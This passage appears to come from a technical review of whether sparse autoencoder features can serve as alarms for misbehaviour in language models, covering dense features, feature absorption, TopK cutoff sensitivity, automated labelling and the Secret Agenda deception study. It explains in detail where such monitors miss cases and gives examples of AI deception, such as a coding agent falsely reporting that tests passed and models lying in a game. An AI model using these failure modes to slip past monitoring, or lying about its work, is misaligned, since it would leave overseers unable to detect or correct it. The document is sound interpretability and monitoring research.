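Dense features may be artefacts of training, or they may represent something relevant on every token, such as how far the model has got in a sentence. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more of them than Gated SAEs, an earlier design, and a large activation mean can by itself make a feature fire on everything. Both facts suggest that dense features are artefacts. A developer can safely remove artefacts, but the monitor loses information if any of the removed features carry a real signal.

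### Removing the dense directions

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense features are artefacts, using the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK SAE on a billion tokens of web text and deleted the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations. They then trained a new SAE on what remained. For comparison, they trained another SAE after deleting the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features.

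The new SAE developed very few dense features, while the comparison SAE still had many. This suggests that training does not produce dense features regardless of the data. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 features. The number of dense features also levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training would not have removed them.

The experiment shows that dense features respond to something in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A large constant component in the activations would also lie in the deleted subspace, and deleting it would remove the features it causes. Some dense features do point along the SAE's learned offset, so a constant component may explain part of the result.

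*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper by Sun and others, reports that the dense subspace is stable when researchers retrain the SAE from different random weights, but the individual dense features are not. This is probably because sparsity does little to determine their directions. When several features are active together most of the time, different sets of directions in the same subspace can reconstruct the activation equally well.

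Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives further evidence that dense features are real. The team examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's layers instead of reconstructing its activations. They found plausible interpretations for six, mostly related to grammar and punctuation, such as commas and newlines. These general features remained even though the transcoder had 30 million features available and training could have split them into rarer ones. The results are informal, and Anthropic asks readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting.

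### Two features for one line

Most dense features in SAEs come in antipodal pairs, meaning that two features point in almost exactly opposite directions. The reason is probably that feature strengths cannot be negative. Suppose the model stores a quantity $t$ along a direction $v$, and $t$ ranges from −3 to 3. A feature with direction $v$ can represent only the positive values. To cover the whole line, the SAE needs a second feature with direction $-v$:

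$$f_1 = \max(t, 0), \qquad f_2 = \max(-t, 0), \qquad t = f_1 - f_2$$

If $t$ is seldom exactly zero, one of the two features is active on nearly every token.

Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. For feature $i$, they compared its encoder and decoder directions with those of every other feature $j$ and took the largest product of the two cosine similarities:

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\Big(\cos\big(w^{\text{enc}}_i, w^{\text{enc}}_j\big)\cdot \cos\big(w^{\text{dec}}_i, w^{\text{dec}}_j\big)\Big)$$

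If both similarities are −0.97, the score is 0.94. Two nearly identical features would also score high, but the team found no such duplicates. Most dense features scored above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Anthropic found no pairs of nearly opposite features in its transcoder, which solves a different problem.

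The two ends of a line need not have opposite meanings. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE whose features can take negative values, so one feature covers both ends. Judges found a coherent opposition between the ends in only 2 of 135 cases. The study did not select these features for density, but it suggests that a developer who labels one feature of a pair "honest" cannot assume the other means "dishonest".

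### What dense features represent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features of Google's JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automated test for each.

| Class | What the feature follows | Where it appears | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10; text throughout | Rank correlation with the distance above 0.4 in size |
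| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text | Middle layers | Over 75% of changes under steering go the intended way |
| Entropy-related | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Last layers | Over 0.2 of the encoder weight in ten such directions |
| Initial letter | The first letter of the next token | Dense only in the last layer | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter |
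| Part of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as against function words | Early layers | AUROC above 0.75 |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Throughout | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

One paragraph feature did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks. The initial-letter features raise or lower the probability of a large group of tokens. One of them fires on 16 percent of tokens, and of the 100 tokens whose probability it changes most, 98 begin with R.

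The entropy-related features are the best evidence that the model uses a dense signal. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the possible tokens, so a confident prediction has low entropy. The model rescales its last activation to a standard length before converting it into token scores, and some directions in that activation have almost no direct effect on the scores. Suppose the part of the activation that affects the scores has length 3, and a perpendicular part that doesn't has length 4. The whole has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the first part to 0.6. Without the perpendicular part, the first part would have length 1 after rescaling, which would make the scores two-thirds larger and the prediction more confident.

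When Sun and colleagues removed the information along one such pair of features, the entropy of the model's predictions fell. As this mechanism implies, the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling factor fixed. Removing other features in the class hardly changed the entropy.

The six classes cover less than half of all dense features. The principal-component features are classified, but their meaning is unknown because the test identifies only their direction.

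### Features whose meaning changes with the text

Context-binding features cause the most trouble for a monitor that relies on labels. They fire on long runs of consecutive tokens, and within a pair, the active feature often switches when the subject changes. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

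Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair works like a register, a storage slot in which the model marks whichever idea is currently active. They tested this by steering, which means changing the activations while the model writes:

1. They gave Gemma a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each feature of the pair fired for at least five tokens in a row.
2. Gemma continued the text without any change.
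3. Gemma continued it again, once steered towards each feature. The researchers first removed the pair's subspace from the activation and then added the chosen feature's direction, at twice the strength it had shown in that text.
4. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each continuation was more like the first feature's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.

When steering changed the verdict for one pair at layer 13, the change went in the intended direction 81.5 percent of the time.

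They then compared verdicts for the 11 highest-scoring pairs using phrases from the same text and phrases from other texts. Given phrases from the same text, the judge could not place 2 to 5 percent of the continuations, compared with 53 to 80 percent given phrases from other texts. Steering therefore moved the model towards what the feature had marked in that text, but the judge could tell little about what that was from the feature's activity elsewhere.

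This is good evidence that the features affect what the model writes, but weaker evidence that they have no general meaning. Phrases from the same text as the continuation share its subject and vocabulary, which makes the judge's task easier for any feature. Repeating the comparison with ordinary sparse features would show how much of the gap is specific to dense ones. The 11 pairs were also the most successful ones, and a single model judged them all.

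Sun and colleagues don't claim to have proved a binding mechanism, and they accept that the features might represent some abstract property that nobody has named. They also don't claim that every dense feature is meaningful. Some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, and others may span the right subspace without lining up with the directions the model uses.

A fixed label doesn't suit this kind of feature. When the team asked a language model to explain one such feature from five passages of a single text, its answers were specific, such as a series of novels or a rock band. When the passages came from different texts, its answers were vague, such as "specific, named entities". A safety team might label such a feature "hiding a failed test" because that is what it marks in one agent's transcript. The label may be accurate for that transcript, but the feature could mark something unrelated,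 such as catering invoices, in the next one.

### Thresholds and classifiers

An alarm that goes off whenever a dense feature fires is useless. If the feature fires on 10 percent of tokens, a million tokens produce 100,000 alarms. If the model is deceptive on ten of those million tokens and the feature fires on all ten, 99,990 of the alarms are false. Flagging whole replies instead of tokens doesn't help, because 99.5 percent of 50-token replies would be flagged if the firings were independent. Real firings come in clusters, which lowers that share, but the alarm would still flag far too many replies.

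Raising the threshold reduces the number of alarms. If only one token in 10,000 exceeds it, a million tokens produce 100 alarms, which people could review. But this works only if the behaviour produces the feature's strongest activations. If a context-binding feature has an activation of 8 both during a cover-up in one transcript and during a discussion of novels in another, no threshold can separate them. A threshold on one feature of an antipodal pair also misses everything that activates the opposite feature, because the first feature is then zero.

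A classifier over many features can combine the pair into one signed reading, $r = f_1 - f_2$, and use it differently depending on the other features. Suppose $r$ is 2 for deceit and −2 for honesty in contracts, and the reverse in casual chat. If the deceitful and honest examples are each split evenly between contracts and chat, $r$ averages zero for both, so a linear classifier can't use $r$ alone to tell them apart. A decision tree or a small neural network can learn to reverse the sign when a feature for legal language is active.

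The classifier needs labelled examples from both settings to learn this rule. If the meaning of $r$ changes from one document to the next, there may be no stable rule to learn. Dense features can also mislead the classifier. If the deceptive training examples are longer than the honest ones, a position feature will separate them well, and the classifier may learn to detect length rather than deception.

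### Penalizing dense features

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to prevent dense features from forming. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the usual sparsity penalty depends only on the average number of active features. One feature that fires on half of all tokens costs as much as five that each fire on a tenth. In 2025 they added a term that grows with the square of the firing rate. If $p_i$ is the firing rate of feature $i$, the new penalty has the form

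$$S = \lambda \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the rate at which the second term becomes important. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the one feature costs $3\lambda$ and the five together cost $\lambda$.

The modified penalty largely eliminated dense features in SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

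Whether the features became easier to interpret depends on how their scores are averaged. At the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, the figures from Sun and colleagues imply about 105 dense features out of 16,384, or 0.6 percent, so they hardly affect an average over all features. But each fires on more than 10 percent of tokens, so on average at least ten are active per token, and anyone reading the list of active features will see them often. Smith and colleagues therefore weighted each feature's score by its firing rate. On that measure, the new penalty tended to do better than the standard one.

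They were not sure they had solved the problem. The calculation above shows why, since the easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to split one obscure dense feature into five equally obscure ones that fire less often. Sun and colleagues object more generally to penalties that remove features representing real signals.

Google nevertheless used a frequency penalty for the whole Gemma Scope 2 collection, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. In tests on 50,000 passages, McDougall and colleagues found that an aggressive version eliminated every feature with a firing rate above 10 percent. But nouns make up well over a tenth of ordinary English text, so no single feature in these SAEs can fire on all nouns. The information may have moved to several rarer features or to the reconstruction error, and firing rates alone can't show which. The penalty also works against an expected benefit of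 Matryoshka training, which the collection uses too. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which released a separate set of SAEs, predicts that this kind of training will produce more meaningful dense features, including ones for parts of speech.

Two designs from 2026 change the form of a feature instead of penalizing its firing rate. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* replaces a pair of nearly antipodal features with a single signed feature. Pushing a signed feature up and down had opposite effects on the model. Driving the two features of a nearly antipodal pair in opposition did not, and scored about as poorly as random directions. This is reason to doubt that such pairs always act as a single axis in the model, even if their geometry suggests it.

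*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and makes each dictionary unit a whole subspace. The encoder divides the code into blocks of several numbers, keeps the few blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. Using more numbers within an active block does not increase the sparsity penalty, so training is less likely to split a concept that needs several dimensions. A second penalty reduces the number of dimensions each block uses to what its concept requires.

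A monitor built on such blocks would need a different kind of alarm, because a block's length shows how strongly its subspace is active but not in which direction. If one direction in a block accompanies deceit and another politeness, an alarm based on length goes off for both. The developers would have to find the relevant direction, which again requires labelled examples of the behaviour.

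## Features that stay silent when their concept is present

A feature can fire too rarely to serve as an alarm, just as a dense feature fires too often. The dictionary may contain a feature whose strongest examples convince readers that it represents deception, yet the feature may stay at zero during many deceptions. This violates premise 3, and it is harder to notice than a concept missing from the dictionary because the developers have found the feature they were looking for.

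### What the strongest examples show

People usually judge a feature by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. Suppose a sample of text contains 500 harmful requests, and a feature labelled "harmful requests" fires on 50 of them and on nothing else. Every top example is a harmful request, so the label looks right. The feature's precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is 100 percent, but its recall, the share of harmful requests on which it fires, is 10 percent. Reading more top examples would not reveal the 450 missed requests, because the list includes only passages on which the feature fired.

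To measure recall, researchers must collect examples of the concept without using the feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) did this in *A is for Absorption* with the first letter of a word, which a computer can label perfectly. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with text that ended with a line such as "dog has the first letter:" and took the activation at the word "dog". They trained a linear probe for each letter, then picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe.

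No SAE in Google's Gemma Scope collection matched the probes. Letter features had high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features, and the reverse in SAEs with many. The average F1 score was highest with 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best number also varied by letter, and uncommon letters such as Z did best with the smallest number. A developer therefore can't assume that the number that works best on average suits a particular alarm.

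### How absorption works

One feature at layer 3 seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe for initial S classified it correctly. Another feature, which fires on variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature does on other words, so it added roughly as much of the probe's direction to the reconstruction.

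Chanin and his co-authors then checked that the model used this contribution by setting the "short" feature to zero. This lowered the score of the letter S, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6, while zeroing any other feature lowered it by less than 0.5. Zeroing the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect after they removed the S component from its direction.

They call this absorption: a general feature falls silent on some of its cases because a more specific feature has taken them over. Their proof that training rewards it needs only two concepts. Let $a$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $b$ the direction for everything else about "short", with both of length one and perpendicular. Every token with $b$ also has $a$. Now consider an SAE with two features, where $\delta$ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

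$$f_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((a - \delta b)\cdot x\big), \qquad f_2 = \text{ReLU}(b \cdot x), \qquad \hat{x} = f_1\, a + f_2\,(b + \delta a)$$

For any other word beginning with S, the activation is $a$. The general feature $f_1$ then reads 1, the specific feature $f_2$ reads 0, and the reconstruction is perfect. For "short", the activation is $a + b$, so $f_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $f_2 = 1$, and

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,a + b + \delta a = a + b$$

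The reconstruction is again perfect for every $\delta$. But the two features' strengths add up to $2 - \delta$, so an SAE whose loss penalizes feature strength has a lower loss the more it absorbs. At $\delta = 1$ the general feature is silent on "short", but the reconstruction error is still zero, so it can't be used to detect this.

An SAE penalised for the number of active features benefits from absorption only at $\delta = 1$, when one feature is active in place of two. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k active features, which the SAE can use to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues also found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE on synthetic data.

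Absorption can also be partial. In a test where the general concept's strength varied, the general feature fired weakly, at 0.22, when both concepts had strength 1, and not at all when the general concept's strength dropped to 0.75. In another test, the specific concept occurred without the general one in 5 percent of its cases. The general feature's activation was then 0.67 when both concepts were present, compared with 1 when the general concept occurred alone. An alarm with a threshold of 0.7 would miss all the cases where both concepts were present, even those where the feature was active.

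Absorption differs from splitting, in which an SAE divides a concept among several features. At layer 0, one SAE had a feature for words beginning with a lowercase L and another for words beginning with a capital L. A monitor that uses both misses little, and their top examples show how they divide the concept. Absorption leaves gaps that follow no such rule, so a developer could not predict from a word's letters or case that a feature would miss "short".

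### How common it is

To count absorbed words, Chanin and colleagues used a sparse classifier to find all the features that a letter had split into. They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which all these features were silent. A word counted as absorbed if one other feature was clearly the most important for spelling it and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly classified as beginning with the letter.

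Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including SAEs for small Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token. The measure probably understates the problem, because it doesn't count partial absorption or cases in which several features share the general concept's contribution. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma's 26, because by then the model has moved information about the letter to another token.

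The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) includes a variant of this measure. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a 30 percent score, which means that the main feature misses three of ten cases and other features cover them. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports scores of 36.3, 33.1 and 26.3, presumably in percent, for SAEs at layers 10, 14 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B. The spread around each score is about 20 points, so they give only a rough idea of how large the problem is. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), SAEBench reports partial absorption as a separate score.

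These rates all concern spelling, but absorption could also affect a safety alarm. Suppose a coding agent sometimes lies, and 60 of every 100 lies are claims that its tests have passed. An SAE trained on the agent's transcripts learns a general feature for deception and a specific one for false claims about tests. Deception is present whenever the specific feature fires, so training can move the deception direction into the specific feature and stop the general one from firing on those claims.

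The general feature's top examples would still show forged letters and invented excuses, and its label would look right. An alarm based on it would catch at most 40 of the 100 lies. It would miss the most common lie because that lie is common enough to have its own feature. The example holds only if the model represents all these lies with one shared direction, as it does for words beginning with S, and that is far from certain.

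### Testing features on new text

Absorption studies need a concept defined in advance. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for misses without defining a concept first. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly. They had the language model GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activated it. The method doesn't use the feature's label, so a wrong label can't lower the score.

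In an SAE with about a million features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, an automated test rated 1,347 features as highly interpretable. Most of these fired on more than half of the new texts meant to contain their concept, but 82 fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. People who did not know where each text came from then compared 62 of the missed texts with the feature's real examples. They judged 79 percent of the missed texts indistinguishable from those examples, against 83 percent for other passages that had activated the feature. The similar rates indicate that the features had missed valid examples of their concepts.

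Eighty-two of 1,347 is only 6 percent, but the sample was favourable because the study left out features that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and features that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages. Together, the two filters removed 79 percent of features at this width. They would be especially likely to remove features for unusual conduct, or for conduct that only a long context reveals.

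Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in seven SAE designs. Absorption may partly explain it, because a larger dictionary has more specific features that can activate in place of general ones.

### The cutoff in TopK SAEs

In a TopK SAE, a feature can also be inactive because enough other features activate more strongly. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested how often a change of wording causes this. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, checked by hand that the meaning was the same, and measured the probability that a feature active on the original was still active on the paraphrase. This is a narrower test of sensitivity than using newly written text, because the content stays the same.

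The experiment used TopK SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, with three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features) and three limits on how many features could be active at once. Each of the nine combinations had three training runs of ten million tokens. The table averages over the widths and covers only features that fire on 0.5 to 5 percent of activations. A text counts as having a crowded cutoff if the values of the last feature selected and the first one rejected differ by less than 0.01.

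| Active budget, k | Sensitivity | Texts with a crowded cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Raising the budget $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by almost 15 percentage points, while the averages for the three widths differed by only 1.9 points. The larger budget also improved reconstruction, reducing the mean squared error in the widest dictionary from 1.35 to 0.89. A developer who chose the budget by reconstruction error would have picked the SAE whose less common features were least reliable.

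Huang and colleagues explain the result by each feature's margin, the distance between its measurement and the cutoff. If a paraphrase changes the margin $m$ by $\eta$, the feature drops out when $\eta < -m$. Features with small margins should therefore drop out most often, and they did. When the researchers sorted the cases into eight equal groups by margin, 94.1 percent of features dropped out in the group nearest the cutoff and 0.6 percent in the group farthest from it.

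If paraphrasing raised and lowered the measurements equally often, a feature just above the cutoff would drop out about half the time. The much higher rate suggests that features near the cutoff were often selected because of the original wording. The first figure may also be too high, because it appears to count features that never fired. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of 295 pairs of texts, so they appear to include every selected feature. With a budget of 128, some selected features have negative measurements, which the SAE sets to zero.

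The effect also occurs in a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, as well as in TopK SAEs. In the JumpReLU SAE, 61.8 percent of the features nearest their thresholds dropped out when the text was paraphrased, compared with 1.5 percent of those farthest away. The nearest group averaged 0.10 above the threshold on the original text and 0.34 below it on the paraphrase.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that many features can be close to the selection cutoff even when an SAE selects few of them. Li used five pairs of public TopK SAEs that select 16 or 32 features per token in small Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Weakening the feature by a tenth changed the selection in 19 to 25 percent.

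Tian and colleagues found higher average sensitivity in SAEs with more active features, which seems to contradict the table. Both findings can probably be true. Tian and colleagues modelled their new texts mainly on each feature's strongest examples, and allowing more active features makes it easier for a strong feature to be selected. Huang and colleagues counted every text on which a feature was active. Allowing more active features adds many weak activations to that count, and small changes in wording can remove them. It also changes which features fall in the 0.5 to 5 percent range, so each row of the table covers a different set of features.

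The effect of a larger budget on an alarm therefore depends on how strongly the behaviour activates its feature. Absorption is more common when few features can be active, so lowering the budget to reduce crowding at the cutoff may cause other misses.

Several features of the TopK study limit what it can establish about safety monitors:

- Huang and colleagues call features that fire on 0.5 to 5 percent of activations "rare", but a feature for deception should fire far less often. In the widest dictionary with the largest budget, about 8,760 of 11,892 live features fired on less than 0.5 percent, and the averages leave them out because they had too few cases.
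- The researchers averaged the activations of up to 64 tokens into one vector and ran the SAE on that, whereas an alarm reads single tokens.
- Ten million tokens is a short training run, and sensitivity was still falling. With 12,288 features and a budget of 128, it was 0.793 after 200,000 tokens, 0.748 after a million and 0.585 after ten million.
- The last of these figures is itself uncertain. An appendix gives 0.454 for what appear to be the same SAEs, with identical reconstruction error, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

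### Watching more features or more tokens

A monitor could watch several related features and raise an alarm if any of them fires. If each of three features misses 30 percent of cases and the misses are independent, all three miss the same case only $0.3^3 = 2.7$ percent of the time.

Now suppose that 20 percent of cases silence all three features for a common reason, and that each feature independently misses one in eight of the others. Each feature still misses 30 percent of cases, but the share that all three miss is

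$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^3 \approx 20.2\%$$

Adding more features of the same kind cannot bring the miss rate below 20 percent, and each added feature raises false alarms of its own. If ten features each raise a false alarm on 1 percent of honest replies, together they may flag nearly 10 percent of those replies.

The first-letter experiment gives direct evidence of such shared misses. Chanin and colleagues counted a word as absorbed only if all the features for its letter were silent, so monitoring the whole group would have missed all of these words. In a TopK SAE, the shared cutoff is another likely cause, because a token that strongly activates many unrelated features raises the cutoff for every feature on the monitor's list.

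Developers could add the absorbing features to the list, but they would have to find them first. "Short" was one exception among many, and the label of its feature doesn't indicate that the feature carries information about the letter S. The researchers found this feature with a linear probe, and a team that had such a probe for deception could use the probe itself as the alarm.

Monitoring a feature across many tokens has a similar limit. If the feature fired independently on each token, it would seldom stay silent throughout a long lie. But the tokens of one lie share a subject and a style, so a specific feature that fires in place of the general one on one token will often do so on the next. Tian and colleagues scored whole texts rather than single tokens, and 23 highly interpretable features still missed at least 80% of texts.

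A monitor can avoid the TopK cutoff by reading the feature's measurement before the SAE sets it to zero. This would preserve measurements that narrowly miss the cutoff and require almost no extra computation, but the developers would need a new threshold, and Huang and colleagues did not test it. It would not undo absorption, because full absorption in the "short" example makes the encoder's measurement $(a - b)\cdot(a + b) = 0$ before any cutoff applies.

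### Repairs during training

Huang and colleagues tried to make features hold their rank when the wording changes. Their method, pairwise rank stabilization, adds a penalty for every feature $i$ that is active on a text $x$ but weak on its paraphrase $x'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\, \big[\gamma - \big(z_i(x') - B(x')\big)\big]_+$$

Here $z_i(x')$ is the feature's measurement on the paraphrase, and $B(x')$ is a smooth average of the eight measurements just below the cutoff. The bracket $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative values to zero, so the penalty is zero once $z_i(x')$ exceeds $B(x')$ by the small margin $\gamma$.

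The sensitivity of features in the 0.5 to 5 percent range rose 8.8 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555, on 1,712 pairs of texts not used to choose the method or its settings. The gain was 12.3 points on the smaller set used to choose the settings. Reconstruction error rose only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.888. A simpler attempt, which widened the gap at the cutoff for all features, quadrupled the reconstruction error, left more than a quarter of the dictionary dead and lowered sensitivity.

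The repair did less for newer models. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was already above 0.92, and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B. Even on GPT-2, much of the gain may not make a monitor more useful. In a separate check, the share of active features that stayed active on a true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the share that also fired on a paraphrase of unrelated text rose from 0.452 to 0.507. The repaired features fired more often on both related and unrelated text, which would cause more false alarms in a monitor.

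Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known remedy for absorption. They contain nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. In the example of "short", suppose the smallest dictionary contains the general feature but not the specific one. Its reconstruction is $(1 - \delta)a$, with a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$, so absorption now increases the error. If the two dictionaries' errors count equally and the penalty is 0.2 per unit of feature strength, the total loss is lowest at $\delta = 0.1$. The general feature then has a strength of 0.9 on "short" instead of zero.

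In the toy model of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an ordinary SAE's general feature went silent whenever a specific one fired, a failure called feature absorption, and Matryoshka training avoided it. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) report in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that Matryoshka SAEs show substantially less absorption than other designs on Gemma 2 2B. Such comparisons need to cover several sparsity levels, because many *SAEBench* scores depend strongly on sparsity, as the paper itself notes.

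The protection depends on which level of the dictionary contains the general feature. In *HiPACE* (2026), a theoretical analysis of absorption, the result that the smallest dictionary learns the general concept requires an extra assumption about the data or the training. The smallest dictionaries also favour broad, frequent concepts, so a general deception feature may be too rare to be included. If it is on the same level as features for specific kinds of deception, they can still absorb it.

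Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less accurately than competing SAEs, and they take more compute to train because they produce several reconstructions. They also don't prevent all misses. Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka features also fell as the dictionaries grew wider.

Martin-Linares and Ling try to make the general features more consistent between training runs. After each run, they keep the encoder directions of the features that matter most for the model's next-token predictions, then retrain everything else. Seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B left a core of 197 features, and SAEs built around it did better on several benchmark scores. Repeated training takes a lot of compute, and the main version doesn't count the core towards the limit on active features, so up to 197 extra features can be active on every token. The selection rule also favours features that matter for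 ordinary predictions, so a feature for rare misconduct is unlikely to enter the core.

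## Whether a feature's label matches the behaviour

A feature that fires reliably is still useless as an alarm if it responds to something other than the behaviour. Developers usually choose a feature by its label, and premise 4 is that the label is right.

### How labels are made

A large dictionary has far too many features for people to read, so developers have language models write the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source pipeline with three steps:

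1. They run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires.
2. They show another model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages on which the feature fired. Each passage is 32 tokens long, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed. Llama writes a short description of the pattern.
3. A scoring model reads the description and predicts where the feature fires in other passages.

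Writing a million labels this way cost about $200. The scores differ in what the scoring model has to predict. In detection, it decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. In simulation, an older and more expensive method, it predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 labels and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

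The choice of passages affects the label. Given only the strongest examples, Llama wrote specific labels that fitted those examples but failed to predict many weaker firings, while examples from the whole range of strengths made some labels too broad to be useful. A score calculated only on the strongest examples would miss the failures on weaker firings. *ScopeSAE* still uses a feature's top passages, from which GPT-4o produces both a description and an interpretability score. The researchers checked GPT-4o's judgements against human annotators, but agreement about the top passages can't show what the feature does elsewhere. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reasonably describes such a label as a hypothesis about the feature's function.

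A label can also score well when the feature misses much of the behaviour the label describes. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. Suppose the scoring model is right on 90 percent of each group, and the feature fires on one in 10,000 passages of ordinary text. In a million passages, the feature fires on 100, and the scoring model correctly predicts 90 of them. But it also predicts that the feature will fire on 10 percent of the other 999,900 passages, which is 99,990 passages. Some of these predictions are the scoring model's mistakes, but the rest are for passages that fit the label, and a developer who relied on the label would expect an alarm on them.

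### Text about deception and deception by the model

The passages behind a label usually come from web text, where deception appears mainly as a subject: swindlers, spies, fraud trials. A feature that responds to this subject may get the label "deception", although a safety team wants one that fires when the model itself deceives someone. Here are four things a coding assistant might write:

| What the model writes | Is deception the subject? | Is the model deceiving? |
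|---|---|---|
| A summary of a fraud trial | Yes | No |
| "All tests passed", when two failed | No | Yes |
| "I would never lie to you. All tests passed", when two failed | Yes | Yes |
| A correct recipe for bread | No | No |

A scoring test on web text consists almost entirely of passages like the first and the last, where the label "deception" would predict a subject feature's firings well. Only cases like the second would show that the feature doesn't track the model's own lies.

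Such cases are also hard to recognize from a short passage. Whether "All tests passed" is a lie depends on test results that may have appeared thousands of tokens earlier, and in that case a labelling model that sees only 32 tokens can't distinguish the lie from an honest report. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that are active over longer contexts.

The two kinds of feature could still overlap. A language model learns to write a liar's speech from text about liars, and it may use some of the same directions when it deceives a user, though how often it does so would have to be measured.

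### The Secret Agenda study

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, compared labelled deception features with actual lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players have hidden roles and try to win an election. They told the model to play ruthlessly to win, made it the Fascist Leader and gave it a transcript of five invented rounds. In the sixth round, the model was a candidate for president, and two other players demanded to know whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. It would win if elected. A rule forbade lying in speeches, but nobody enforced it and the new president could pardon offenders.

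All 38 models lied at least once. When the researchers renamed the sides Snails and Slugs, all six models they tested lied at least once. Models also lied in other versions, such as Day against Night.

Lying "at least once" is a weak criterion, because the number of games per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies in a tenth of its games has a 19 percent chance of lying at least once in two games and a 96 percent chance in 30. Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 games, while the study reports a rate of 100 percent for frontier models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw conclusions about spontaneous lying because they instructed the models to win. This limitation matters less for testing an alarm, which only requires statements that are certainly false.

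Which feature should fire depends on the kind of lie. The user set up the game and isn't the one being misled, so a feature specific to deceiving users might correctly stay inactive. A feature for characters deceiving one another should fire.

#### Labelled features in Gemma

The team searched a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features for labels containing words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four of the features they found were silent during most of the lies:

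- "deception and betrayal"
- "deception and manipulation"
- "falsehoods in political speech"
- "misinformation in news contexts"

Only one feature, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. The four features also mostly did not fire on selected examples from an earlier experiment by Scheurer and others, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of inside information.

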